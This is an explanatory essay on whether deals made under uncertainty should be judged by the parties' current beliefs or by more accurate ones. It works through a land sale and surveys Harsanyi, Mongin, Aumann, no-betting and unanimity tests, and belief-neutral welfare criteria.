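# Whether a deal should be judged by what the parties believe now or by more accurate beliefs

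## What is being asked, shown on the sale of a plot of land

The worth of a deal under uncertainty depends on facts that the parties do not know for certain when they make it. Each party decides by its own estimate of those facts. Two parties can therefore both welcome a deal because they disagree, as when a buyer expects a share to rise and the seller expects it to fall. Each gains by its own estimate, but the estimates contradict each other, so at least one party is mistaken. Anyone judging whether the deal is good has to choose between the beliefs the parties hold when they sign and more accurate beliefs, which might show that one party is losing.

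Welfare economists face this problem when they ask whether free trade in financial assets benefits the traders. Social choice theorists, who study how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, face it when the members disagree about facts as well as aims. The problem also arises in computer science, in work on machines that act for several people at once.

A party's utility for an outcome is a number that represents how much it likes that outcome. Its probability for an uncertain fact is a degree of belief, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a degree of belief of 0.8 (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Under expected utility theory, a party should choose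 the act with the highest expected utility.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and an arrangement is Pareto optimal if no such change is possible. Unless stated otherwise, each party's gain is measured by its own current beliefs, meaning the probabilities it assigns when it makes the deal. Negotiators measure gains from the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), which is what a party gets if there is no deal. According to *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2017), both sides can accept a deal only if each prefers it to its BATNA.

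### One plot, two estimates

A seller owns a plot of land that may have ore under it. The plot is worth 100 to either party with ore and 20 without. Assume both parties are risk-neutral. The seller puts the chance of ore at 10% and so values the plot at 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. The buyer puts the chance at 50% and values it at 60. They agree on a price of 44. The seller's BATNA is to keep the plot, and the buyer's is to keep the 44. Each expects to gain 16 from the sale, so it is a Pareto improvement by their current beliefs.

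A shared belief is a single probability of ore, p, used to evaluate the deal for both parties. The plot is then worth 20 + 80p to whoever holds it, so the seller gains 24 − 80p and the buyer gains 80p − 24. These gains add up to zero whatever p is. For example, the buyer loses 16 if p is 10%, and the seller loses 16 if p is 50%. The two parties together expected to gain 32, but they have no combined gain under any single estimate of the chance of ore, whether theirs or anyone else's.

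*No-Betting Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2012) shows what is odd here by comparing two small economies. In the first, Mary and John each have a banana and a mango. Mary values a banana as much as two mangos and John values a mango as much as two bananas, so she trades her mango for his banana. In the second, Ann and Bob each have a dollar. Ann thinks the probability that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year is 2/3, and Bob thinks it is 1/3, so Ann bets her dollar that it will and Bob bets his that it won't. The same equations describe both economies, with 2/3 and 1/3 standing for tastes in the first and probabilities in the second. But Ann and Bob disagree about a fact, so at least one of them must be wrong, whereas Mary can't be mistaken about preferring bananas. Ann and Bob each expect to end up with $1.33 on average, so together they expect about $2.67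 from a pot that holds only $2.

This can happen even if neither Ann nor Bob is a fool. As Gilboa and colleagues point out, more than one set of beliefs is often rational, and some spread of opinion is enough for a market to bring together the people with the most opposed views. A deal, or part of a deal, that the parties want only because their beliefs differ is a bet, and the sale of the plot is one.

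Suppose next that the buyer owns the neighbouring field and has a use for the plot that is worth an extra 30 to it, whether or not there is ore. The seller's gain is unchanged. The buyer now gains 80p + 6, and the total gain is 30 at every value of p.

| Shared belief: chance of ore | Plot alone is worth | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain, no special use | Buyer's gain, with the use worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
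| 0% | 20 | +24 | −24 | +6 |
| 10% | 28 | +16 | −16 | +14 |
| 30% | 44 | 0 | 0 | +30 |
| 50% | 60 | −16 | +16 | +46 |
| 100% | 100 | −56 | +56 | +86 |

Under their current beliefs, the parties to this second sale expect to gain a total of 62, with 16 going to the seller and 46 to the buyer. Of that, 30 is value the sale creates by moving the land to someone who can do more with it. The other 32 is the same phantom gain as before, which comes from their disagreement.

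The total gain is 30 at either belief, but the choice of belief still decides who gets it. At the agreed price, the two sides split the gain almost evenly if the chance of ore is 10%, while at 50% the buyer gets all of it plus 16 of the seller's wealth. Both parties gain at any price between 28 and 58 if the chance is 10%, and at any price between 60 and 90 if it is 50%. These ranges don't overlap, so anyone who wants to call the sale good for both sides at a given price has to take some view about the chance of ore.

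### What could count as a more accurate belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple measure of accuracy that philosophers use for degrees of belief. A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and a degree of belief is more accurate the closer it is to that number. On this measure, if there is ore, the buyer's 50% was more accurate than the seller's 10%, even if the buyer got its figure from a dream. Because a lucky guess can be more accurate than a careful estimate in any single case, it is more useful when judging deals to ask what a probability is based on. "More accurate beliefs" will therefore mean probabilities based on more evidence or better reasoning than the current ones. These are still probabilities, so a well-founded 10% remains well founded even if ore is later found.

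Suppose first that, in the sale without the special use, the parties get more evidence from a test drill. The test comes out positive on 90% of plots with ore and on 10% of plots without. Of 1,000 plots that look to the seller like this one, 100 have ore, and 90 of those test positive, as do 90 of the 900 without ore. A positive result therefore raises the seller's probability of ore from 10% to 50% (90 in 180), and the buyer's from 50% to 90%. A negative result lowers the seller's to about 1% and the buyer's to 10%. Either result prevents the sale at 44, because the seller values the plot at 60 after a positive test and the buyer values it at only 28 after a negative one.

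The seller and buyer still disagree after the drilling, so both would accept a sale at a price between 60 and 92 after a positive result, or between 21 and 28 after a negative one. They began with different priors, the probabilities a party holds before seeing the evidence, and the same evidence shifted both in the same direction. Bayesians have long disagreed about whether either prior would count as a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any prior that is internally coherent. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which for them means roughly an even spread over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. Applied crudely to "ore" and "no ore", that rule gives the buyer's 50%, which suggests why it is controversial. If the subjective Bayesians are right, the seller and buyer can look at the same evidence, reason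 without error and still disagree.

A party can also reach more accurate beliefs by reasoning better, without drilling. Suppose the positive test result is already in a file that both parties have read, but the seller took it for routine paperwork and stayed at 10%. Working through the file properly would have brought the seller to 50%. *Bias, Information, Noise* presents a statistical model, drawing on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, that distinguishes forecasters who improve by extracting more information from those who improve by reducing the bias and random scatter in their judgments. The distinction matters somewhat in practice for deals, because evidence costs money and may not exist yet, whereas the seller could have corrected its misreading during the negotiation.

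Hindsight judges a deal by how things turned out. For the plot, that means using the top or bottom row of the table, which is easy to mistake for the most accurate belief. Fire insurance shows the problem with hindsight. In an exercise on risk by Collins, a house worth $1,000,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down, and full cover costs $1,100. The expected loss from fire is $1,000, so on average the owner loses $100 by buying the policy. Most owners would still want it, because losing nearly everything hurts far more than paying the premium. If the owner also has $100,000 besides the house, and utility is the square root of wealth, expected utility is 1,048.08 without cover and 1,048.28 with it, and the owner would pay up to about $1,536 for the policy. The insurer covers thousands of houses and is content with an average profit of $100 on each.

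Both sides use the same probability, and the policy moves a risk from a party that can hardly bear it to one it barely affects, so the policy is not a bet. Ann and Bob, by contrast, each had a safe dollar and created a risk by betting.

If the house never burns, the owner is $1,100 worse off for having bought the policy, and if it does burn, the insurer is $998,900 worse off for having sold it. One side will therefore regret every such policy in hindsight, and people who refused any deal that either side might regret in this way would never insure anything. The owner can't wait to see what happens either, since some deals are possible only while the parties share their uncertainty. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on agreements that people might make before very capable AI arrives, distinguishes this kind of regret from regret over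 flawed reasoning. Both parties to an insurance contract know when they sign that one of them will lose in hindsight, but a party can also discover later that its reasoning was flawed, however things turned out. Suppose that the owner's own papers showed a fire risk of 1 in 10,000 and the owner misplaced a zero. Then $1,100 was a bad price, even if the house burned down the following week.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, state that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to the quality of that decision. They allow outcomes an indirect role. A bad result can be evidence of what the decision maker knew, if the judge has nothing better to go on, and it can help in estimating the odds in the next similar case. Their subjects gave outcomes more weight than this. Twenty students, who were told the odds, rated medical decisions on a scale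 from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). A physician's choice to perform a heart operation with an 8% death rate scored 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found gaps of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64. Outcomes will probably influence people who judge deals after the event in the same way.

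### Who is asking

So far the example has not specified who is judging the sale. If it is the seller, deciding whether to sign, it has only its current beliefs to go by, since any better ones it acquired would become its current beliefs. Advising it to use more accurate beliefs can therefore only mean advising it to look further before signing, such as by paying for the drill, rereading the file, or considering why the buyer is so keen. Its decision also depends on things other than the ore. As Sebenius stresses, a BATNA is often another negotiated deal. If a second buyer offers 50, the seller should refuse 44, even though nobody's estimate of the ore has changed.

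An outsider, such as an economist or a regulator, may have no opinion about the ore but can still see that if the buyer and seller shared a belief, whatever it was, the first sale would create no value and the second would create 30. Gilboa and colleagues take this outsider's view. They argue that the standard case for voluntary trade is much weaker when the trade depends on incompatible beliefs, a situation they call by a borrowed term, "spurious unanimity". They explicitly do not conclude that anyone should regulate such trades. So the seller may be right to sign a sale that an outsider has no reason to endorse, and the lack of endorsement does not justify a ban.

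A joint agent, meaning a machine, mediator or institution that acts for several parties at once, is in a different position again because it has to decide what to do. Suppose the seller and buyer in the first sale appoint a manager with power over both the plot and the 44, and the transfer costs a fee of 2, which they split. A manager that measures each party's gain by that party's own beliefs makes the transfer, since each expects to be 15 better off. A manager that uses any one belief for both parties finds a combined loss of 2 and leaves the plot with the seller. Beforehand, both parties would prefer to appoint the first manager.

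That preference matters because the parties can walk away. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players with different beliefs and aims, who might be nations or a couple buying a domestic robot. He assumes that each knows what the other believes and has already adjusted their own beliefs in response. If sharing a machine does not appeal enough to both, they will use separate machines, and the question of whose values a shared one should serve will no longer matter. His machine also keeps acting as observations come in, so its owners have to agree beforehand whose probabilities it will use once the drilling results are in.

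## Fixed weights, and agreement for opposite reasons, 1955 to 2004

A manager who acts for two parties has to combine their aims somehow. The best-known result on how to do it comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His theorem deals with lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Each member of a group ranks the lotteries by expected utility, and so does the group as a whole. A single condition connects the members to the group: whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, give or take a constant that affects no choice:

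U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Each a is a priority weight, the number by which a joint agent multiplies one party's expected utility before adding up the results. The weights stay the same for every choice the group faces. The theorem doesn't determine their size, and the indifference condition alone allows negative weights. According to *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, all the weights are positive if the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever some member does and nobody prefers the reverse. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that Harsanyi himself worked with indifference and suggested in a footnote adding a stronger condition of this kind.

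The proof uses shared probabilities when it combines lotteries. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the group gets lottery p or lottery q. If everyone gives heads a probability of one half, each member's expected utility for the toss is halfway between that member's expected utilities for p and q, and the group's is halfway between its own two. With other odds, these become averages weighted by the shared probabilities. By the indifference condition, the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. Because it also averages in the same way as theirs, it must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

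The proof fails if the coin is replaced with the ore under the plot, because the seller thinks there is a 10% chance of ore and the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance. The seller's figure then moves a tenth of the way from one option to the other, while the buyer's moves half of the way, so no single proportion applies to both. Critch, who later extended the theorem to parties with different beliefs, said in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that Harsanyi never states the assumption of shared beliefs.

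### What fails when the parties disagree

The Pareto principle requires a group to follow every unanimous preference of its members. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Philippe Mongin (1995) proved that a group whose members disagree about the facts cannot in general do this and also have one probability for each event and one utility function.

Mongin describes his result informally in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997 and published in 2015. The weak Pareto principle applies only when every member strictly prefers one option. Under it, a group can meet the demands only through some kind of dictatorship, in which it adopts one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. The strong Pareto principle also requires the group to side with a member who has a strict preference when nobody objects, and then there is no solution.

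The sale of the plot with a transfer fee of 2 shows how the conflict arises. Both parties want the sale, but a manager who gives them equal weights and applies one belief to both finds a combined loss, whatever that belief is. Changing the weights doesn't help if other deals are possible. Suppose the manager counts the seller's utility twice, and in a new deal the seller stands to win 12 or lose 28, half the stakes in the original sale before the fee, while the buyer still stands to lose 24 or win 56. Both parties want this deal too, but the weighted gains and losses cancel out, so a small fee makes the total negative. The manager could avoid this conflict by giving one party a weight of zero, which would make the other a dictator over utilities. The strong form of the principle rules that out, because a manager who ignored one party would be indifferent to a change that helped that party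 without harming the other.

These requirements cannot all be met, and Mongin reports that most writers would keep the single belief and utility function and give up the duty to follow every unanimous preference. One school of welfare economists, which he illustrates with the work of Peter Hammond (1982), applies the Pareto principle to outcomes but not to uncertain prospects about which people disagree. The group would then add up utilities and apply a belief of its own. Mongin complains that the school hardly explains where that belief should come from, beyond the advice to take all relevant information into account. In the example of the plot, this leaves the most important number, the group's probability, unspecified.

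### Before, during and after private information

People can also disagree about a deal because they judge it at different times, even if they began with the same beliefs. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency. The concepts differ in whether one evaluates people's welfare before anyone has private information (ex ante), after each person has their own (interim), or when everyone's information is known to all (ex post). They also differ in whether one allows for incentive constraints, the limits that arise because people may misreport what they privately know.

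An example with two neighbours illustrates the stages. Each owns a plot like the one in the sale, with an independent 50% chance of ore, and both accept that figure. They consider a pact to split the plots' total value equally. Each neighbour's utility is the square root of their wealth, as in the insurance example.

- Before drilling, each owner's expected utility is 7.24 without the pact and 7.49 with it, so both want to sign.
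- Suppose each has drilled privately and one has found ore. That owner has a utility of 10 without the pact and expects 8.87 with it, and so refuses.
- Once both results are public, the pact can only take 40 from an owner with ore and give it to one without, or change nothing.

Here, current beliefs are those the parties hold at whichever stage they sign. In most negotiations, the parties already know different things, so they sign at the interim stage. Judging a deal at the ex post stage is closer to using more accurate beliefs than to using hindsight, because the pooled information may still leave some risk. For example, pooling two geologists' surveys might raise the estimated chance of ore only to 80%.

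The neighbours' pact is good for both by the beliefs they hold before drilling, though it may be bad for one of them by the beliefs they hold a week later. It isn't a bet, since they agreed on every probability when it was on offer. Waiting for more accurate beliefs would destroy a useful deal here, as it would for fire insurance, even though nobody is mistaken. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how the timing of a commitment interacts with such differences in information.

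Private information also makes it harder to treat a vote as proof that a rule is good or bad. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone may reject a decision rule that is efficient given incentive constraints.

### Whether disagreement should survive a conversation

The neighbours began with the same prior, so any later disagreement between them has to come from what each has seen. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people share a prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different things. Common knowledge is a strong condition, because it requires that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

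An urn example that Mongin uses for another purpose illustrates the mechanism. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then estimate the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew white says 10%, because the other person must also have drawn white. Someone who drew black says 90%. If one draws white and the other black, they disagree widely at first. But once they hear each other's estimates, each can work out what the other drew, and both move to 0%.

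Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey (1982) proved a related result about trade. Suppose that traders share a prior and have already made every exchange that is worthwhile given their tastes and attitudes to risk. New private information cannot then lead to a further trade if it is common knowledge among them that they all strictly prefer to make it. For example, suppose the seller and buyer of the plot both start with a 30% estimate of the chance of ore, so that the plot is worth 44 to each, and only the seller sees the result of the test drill. At a price of 44, the seller will agree only if the test was negative. A buyer who realises this will withdraw, because a plot on sale at 44 has about a 5% chance of ore and is worth roughly 24.

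This theorem rules out the sale in which the buyer has no special use for the land. If the sale goes ahead, the parties must have had different priors, lacked common knowledge of each other's positions, or failed to draw a conclusion they could have drawn. The last would be an error of reasoning, and correcting it would make their beliefs more accurate. An outsider therefore has reason to suspect deals that rest on disagreement, whoever turns out to be right about the ore.

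In the interview with Filan, Critch replies that real parties fall far short of both assumptions. People differ in their genes and upbringing, and a prior, if a human being has one at all, dates from before most of their contact with other people. To illustrate the lack of common knowledge, he imagines two people who argue about privacy from AI systems until they reach the factual question of whether people without it will end up distressed. They both believe that they disagree about a prediction. But one may count a little sweating and a racing mind as distress while the other doesn't, so they never had common knowledge of what they disagreed about.

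This is a good reply to the claim that Aumann proved all disagreement irrational, but it doesn't show that current beliefs are sound. Critch adds that, in his experience, talking for longer always uncovers some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information behind a persistent disagreement. If he is right, many deals that rest on disagreement would look different after the parties had talked for longer.

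People disagree about whether it is reasonable to hold different priors. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online essay, discusses the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people should treat how they came to have their priors as evidence. If a gene makes one sibling optimistic, that sibling knows the gene was inherited at random, not because they had more to be optimistic about. Hanson concludes that neither sibling can accept this and keep an inherited difference in outlook. Wei Dai answers with the example of a robot whose programmer flipped a coin to decide whether the robot should expect coins to land on a given side two-thirds or one-third of the time. Even if the robot knows that its starting belief is arbitrary, it can't use Hanson's rule to work out which belief to adopt instead. The essay sides with Hanson's intuition but acknowledges that it is unclear how the correction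 should work. Critch expects people to have different priors because of genes and culture, which are the sort of origin that Hanson says people should correct for. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that people have different priors than the claim that they should rely on them.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin argues against the Pareto principle by asking what an outside observer can infer from unanimous preference alone. The observer needs reasons for ranking the preferred option first, and Mongin holds that a preference is not by itself a reason, because it may express only a taste. The observer therefore has to look at the parties' own reasons. If those conflict, deciding between them takes a principle beyond the Pareto principle. The agreement, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity, then gives the observer no reason to endorse the option or to oppose it. His argument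 doesn't depend on anyone being irrational or on how the parties came to disagree.

Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a neighbour that is modernising fast. One group in the poor country considers its traditional way of life backward and expects the bridge to end it by bringing an influx of people and products. The other group loves that way of life and thinks the country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so it expects the bridge to add only a little convenience. Both groups want the bridge, and an international organisation is eager to pay for it. Mongin argues that the organisation should not base its case for building on their agreement.

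An invented numerical example shows how much the result depends on keeping each group's beliefs attached to its own values. In it, "no bridge" has a utility of 0 for everyone, and the two groups' utilities are comparable.

| | Chance that the old way of life disappears | Utility if it disappears | Utility if life becomes slightly easier | Expected utility of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisers | 90% | +4 | +1 | +3.7 |
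| Traditionalists | 10% | −10 | +2 | +0.8 |
| Averages of the two groups' beliefs and utilities | 50% | −3 | +1.5 | −0.75 |

Each group favours the bridge on its own probabilities and utilities. An observer who averages the probabilities and the utilities separately, then calculates expected utility from those averages, rejects it. Howard Raiffa had already described this possibility in 1968 for a panel of experts, and he thought the separate averages gave the right answer. The traditionalists support the bridge only because they are 90% sure that the outcome they dread won't happen. They would oppose it if they thought the probability of that outcome was above one in six.

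Mongin also applies the argument to a case without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the old way of life to end but resents the poor becoming more comfortable, because comfortable people make more political demands. The other group wants the poor to be more comfortable but regrets the loss of the old way of life. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. Mongin again denies that their agreement binds the observer.

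This extension makes his position more radical than a complaint about mistaken beliefs, and harder to defend. He defines spurious unanimity as agreement without unanimous reasons, which is broad enough to include Mary and John's exchange of fruit. They trade for different reasons, since Mary wants bananas and John wants mangos, but John doesn't object to Mary's reason, and an observer can accept both. The argument is much stronger where accepting one side's reason means rejecting the other's, as when the two sides give different estimates of the same chance of ore. Later writers, including Gilboa and colleagues and Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, concentrated on beliefs and turned the point into tests for particular trades.

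### The duel, and a narrower duty to follow unanimity

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make the same point with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either can still back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If a gentleman believes he will win with probability w, his expected utility from the duel is w − 5(1 − w), or 6w − 5, so he wants to fight only if w is above about 83%. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects to gain at least 0.1.

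One of the gentlemen will win, so under any shared belief their chances add up to 100% and cannot both be above 83%. Their expected utilities then add up to −4, whichever is the better shot. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives a similar but larger case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society cannot use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that society should stop it.

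They propose keeping the duty to follow unanimity only where people share the relevant beliefs. They count an option as a lottery only if all members agree on the probability of each of its outcomes. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too. This is Harsanyi's condition, restricted to the options for which his proof works. It does not cover the duel or the sale of the plot.

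The condition makes the group's utility function a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. It also makes the group's probability for every event a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to one. If everyone gives an event a probability of one half, everyone is indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Starting from such events, the proof shows that a single linear formula connects the group's probabilities to the members' for all events, including those about which they disagree. A further condition excludes negative weights, which makes the formula a weighted average.

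With equal weights, the manager of the plot would put the chance of ore at 30%, and the gentlemen's society would put each man's chance of winning at 50%. The belief weights can differ from the priority weights, so a group could trust one member's forecasts more while caring equally about everyone's welfare. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler also see a political advantage in having an acceptable way to combine people's views. Without one, a governing party with a slim majority might feel excused from trying to represent anyone else.

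But Mongin uses the urn to show that agreement about a probability can be misleading too. Suppose both people draw white, and each says there is a 10% chance of an even number of white balls. Under the 2004 proposal, the group's belief must also be 10%, although their two observations together make an even number certain. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the general objection that the proposal can force a group to act against the preference all its members would have if they pooled their private information. A planner who knows the members' beliefs in enough detail to apply the proposal could already infer that information from them. In the urn example, the planner can tell that someone has drawn white because that person gives no probability to having drawn black.

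Averaging is therefore a poor substitute for asking people why they believe what they do. It is more defensible when they have shared all their evidence and still disagree because their priors differ, as the seller and buyer do once both have read the test drill result.

Even then, the weights on their beliefs cannot stay fixed as evidence comes in. Suppose the manager starts with the equal-weight average of 30% and the drill gives a positive result. The seller's belief rises to 50% and the buyer's to 90%, so their average is now 70%. But if the manager updates its own 30% on the same result, it gets 79%. To get 79% by averaging, it would have to raise the buyer's weight from half to about 74%. The weight shifts to the buyer because the buyer predicted the result better, having put the chance of a positive result at 50% when the seller put it at 18%.

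## Stricter tests for deals that rest on disagreement, 2014 to 2026

A manager with an averaged belief can rank every option a group might face, but someone must first decide how much weight to give each member's forecasts. Economists who study markets usually ask only whether two people's consent to a trade is enough to call it an improvement. Around 2014, several papers added a further condition to consent. Under these conditions, the deal has to look good when the same probabilities apply to everyone. This requires beliefs to be consistent rather than accurate, so nobody has to find out whose beliefs are right.

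### At least one shared belief must favour the deal

Ann and Bob's bet on the price of oil is the simplest case. Each swaps a safe dollar for a chance of $2. Ann puts the chance of a high price at 2/3 and Bob puts it at 1/3, so each expects 4/3 dollars from the bet.

Let Gᵢ(p) be the amount by which the deal raises party i's expected utility under the probabilities p. Ann and Bob are risk-neutral, so if p is the chance of a high price, Ann's gain is 2p − 1 and Bob's is 1 − 2p. Ann gains only if p is above one half and Bob only if it is below, so they cannot both gain under any shared belief.

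If pᵢ is what party i believes, the ordinary Pareto standard requires Gᵢ(pᵢ) > 0 for everyone the deal affects. (Strictly, it allows some of them to be indifferent, but the tests below do not.) The no-betting test, which Gilboa and colleagues published in 2014, keeps this condition and also requires that there be at least one single belief p₀, whether or not any party holds it, for which Gᵢ(p₀) > 0 for everyone affected. The oil bet meets the first condition but not the second.

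Gilboa and colleagues prove that every pure bet fails their test. Suppose that people who are risk-neutral or risk-averse start with sure amounts of money, then agree to divide the same total differently depending on an uncertain fact. If the bet raised everyone's expected utility under some shared belief p₀, it would also raise everyone's average payoff under p₀, because such people prefer a gamble to a sure amount only if the gamble pays more on average. But the total is fixed, so their average payoffs cannot all rise.

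An outsider can apply the second condition without knowing what the parties believe. It holds exactly when, for every way of weighting the parties' utilities, the weighted total goes up in at least one possible state of the world. Ann and Bob's bet fails under equal weights, because they have $2 between them in both states, with or without the bet. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a pension fund and an investment bank having to show a regulator a single probability under which both would gain. They are cautious about policy in general, but they find the case for restricting bets compelling when an institution manages other people's money. The argument that people are entitled to act on their own odd beliefs doesn't cover a fund that does so with its members' savings.

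The same pattern can occur where no money changes hands. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want an amendment passed and others want it stopped, and each group believes that more than two-thirds of the electorate is on its side. Both groups support a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it. But under any single estimate of the groups' sizes, at least one group would not get the result it expects.

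### Every party's belief must favour the deal

In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) explain the no-betting test by supposing that the two people in such a bet are siblings. Their mother can't tell which of them is wrong, but she can ask them for one consistent story under which both would want to trade. If the two are instead unrelated, one of them, Ann, might consult only her own father. He points out that if she is right, she is taking advantage of the other person's mistake and should have warned that person against the bet.

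The father's standard leads to the unanimity test, which requires Gᵢ(pₖ) > 0 for every party i and every party k. Each party must gain according to its own belief and everyone else's. The oil bet fails the test because Ann expects Bob to lose a third of a dollar, and Bob expects Ann to lose the same amount.

Two examples of start-up companies show how this test differs from the no-betting test. In the first, Agnes has an idea that needs $1 million and will produce a company worth either $10 million or nothing. She puts the chance of success at 90% and has the money, but she won't risk all of it. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund and is risk-neutral, puts the chance at 30%. He provides the million in return for half the profit. Agnes gets $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so she gains at any probability above zero. Barry gains $4.5 million or loses $1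 million, so he gains on average at any probability above about 18%. Although they disagree widely, both gain on average under either person's belief, so the deal passes both tests.

Ada makes a similar agreement with Babbage, again with beliefs of 90% and 30%. She has no money to invest, but she will have to work 16 hours a day for three years. Suppose this is as bad for her as losing $1.5 million. If the probability of success is p, her expected gain in millions of dollars is 4.5p − 1.5, which is positive only if p is above one third. Both of them gain at 90%, so the deal passes the no-betting test. At Babbage's 30%, Ada has an expected loss of $150,000, so the deal fails the unanimity test. In Gayer and colleagues' version, Babbage is glad that people like Ada exist but would advise his own daughter against such a deal.

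The second sale of the plot, in which the buyer has a special use for the land, follows the same pattern. At a price of 44, it passes the no-betting test because both sides gain when judged by the seller's belief, but it fails the unanimity test because the seller loses when judged by the buyer's. No fixed price makes both sides gain under both beliefs, so the unanimity test rejects every fixed-price version of the sale, even though the sale would put the land to better use.

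The parties could pass the test by tying the price to the ore. If the buyer pays 35 when there is no ore and 115 when there is, each side gains 15 either way. But given their current beliefs, the seller expects to gain 16 from the fixed price and the buyer 46, so both would rather sign the fixed-price deal, which fails the test.

### The pillow, and total welfare

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts from a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure that it was natural down, while Wilson put the chance of that at 10% and thought polyester more likely. The loser would pay the winner $100. To settle the bet they had to destroy the pillow by cutting it open, and the winner would replace it for $50. Each therefore saw a 90% chance of netting $50 and a 10% chance of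 losing $100, an expected profit of $35, although together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on a new pillow.

The belief-neutral criterion adds up the parties' gains, all calculated with the same belief, using a fixed priority weight for each party. It repeats the sum for every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, which for the pillow means every probability from 10% to 90%. One arrangement is belief-neutral superior to another if its total is at least as high for every such average and higher for at least one. With equal weights and risk-neutral parties, the bet lowers the total by $50 at every probability, so leaving the pillow alone is superior.

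In the oil bet, the total is $2 whether or not Ann and Bob bet, so with risk-neutral parties and no costs the criterion treats betting and not betting as equal. A broker's fee or a dislike of risk would make the bet inferior. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their money. Each would then choose to stake 60 cents rather than the whole dollar, and by their own beliefs each would expect a utility of about 1.05 instead of 1. But one will end up with $1.60 and the other with $0.40, so their utilities will add up to about 1.90, down from 2, whichever wins.

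The sum depends on the priority weights. If Stiglitz gets much more weight than Wilson, the pillow bet raises the weighted total by Stiglitz's belief, and the criterion no longer ranks it below doing nothing. Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore give a second version without fixed weights. An arrangement is belief-neutral inefficient if, at every mixture of beliefs, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. By Stiglitz's belief, the bet is worth +$35 to him and −$85 to Wilson. If Wilson handed him $80 and they kept the pillow, they would get +$80 and −$80, which is better for both. At each of the other mixtures, a different transfer would also leave both better off than the bet. Wilson would never agree to hand over $80, since he expects to win. The transfers show only that the bet is wasteful by every belief in the range.

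The criterion goes further than the no-betting test here. The pillow bet fails the no-betting test, but that test doesn't rank not betting above the bet, because both men wanted to bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues can rank the bet lower because they set aside what each party expects under its own belief. They justify this on the grounds that the planner knows somebody's belief is distorted, for instance by overconfidence, but doesn't know whose.

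Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that such knowledge can come from psychological evidence or from ruling out other motives. For example, people invest heavily in their own employers and in related companies, and tend to lose money by it. They can't be doing this to spread their risks, because that would mean buying something else, and if they had superior information, they should have made a profit. This argument is persuasive for these investors but weaker for the seller and buyer of the plot, whose priors may differ without either having made a mistake. Brunnermeier and colleagues say they leave such differences out of their analysis.

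Some deals cannot be ranked this way. Suppose Wilson had instead been 90% sure that the pillow contained poison, and that removing a poisonous pillow was worth $100 and required no replacement. If Stiglitz thought the chance of poison was only 10%, the bet would have an expected total loss of $35 under his belief and an expected total gain of $85 under Wilson's. Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend leaving the market alone in such cases. Trade based on disagreement is also not always wasteful by their criterion. The hope of beating other traders can encourage people to collect information that makes prices more useful to everyone, and an optimistic buyer can keep a market going that would otherwise collapse because sellers know more than buyers.

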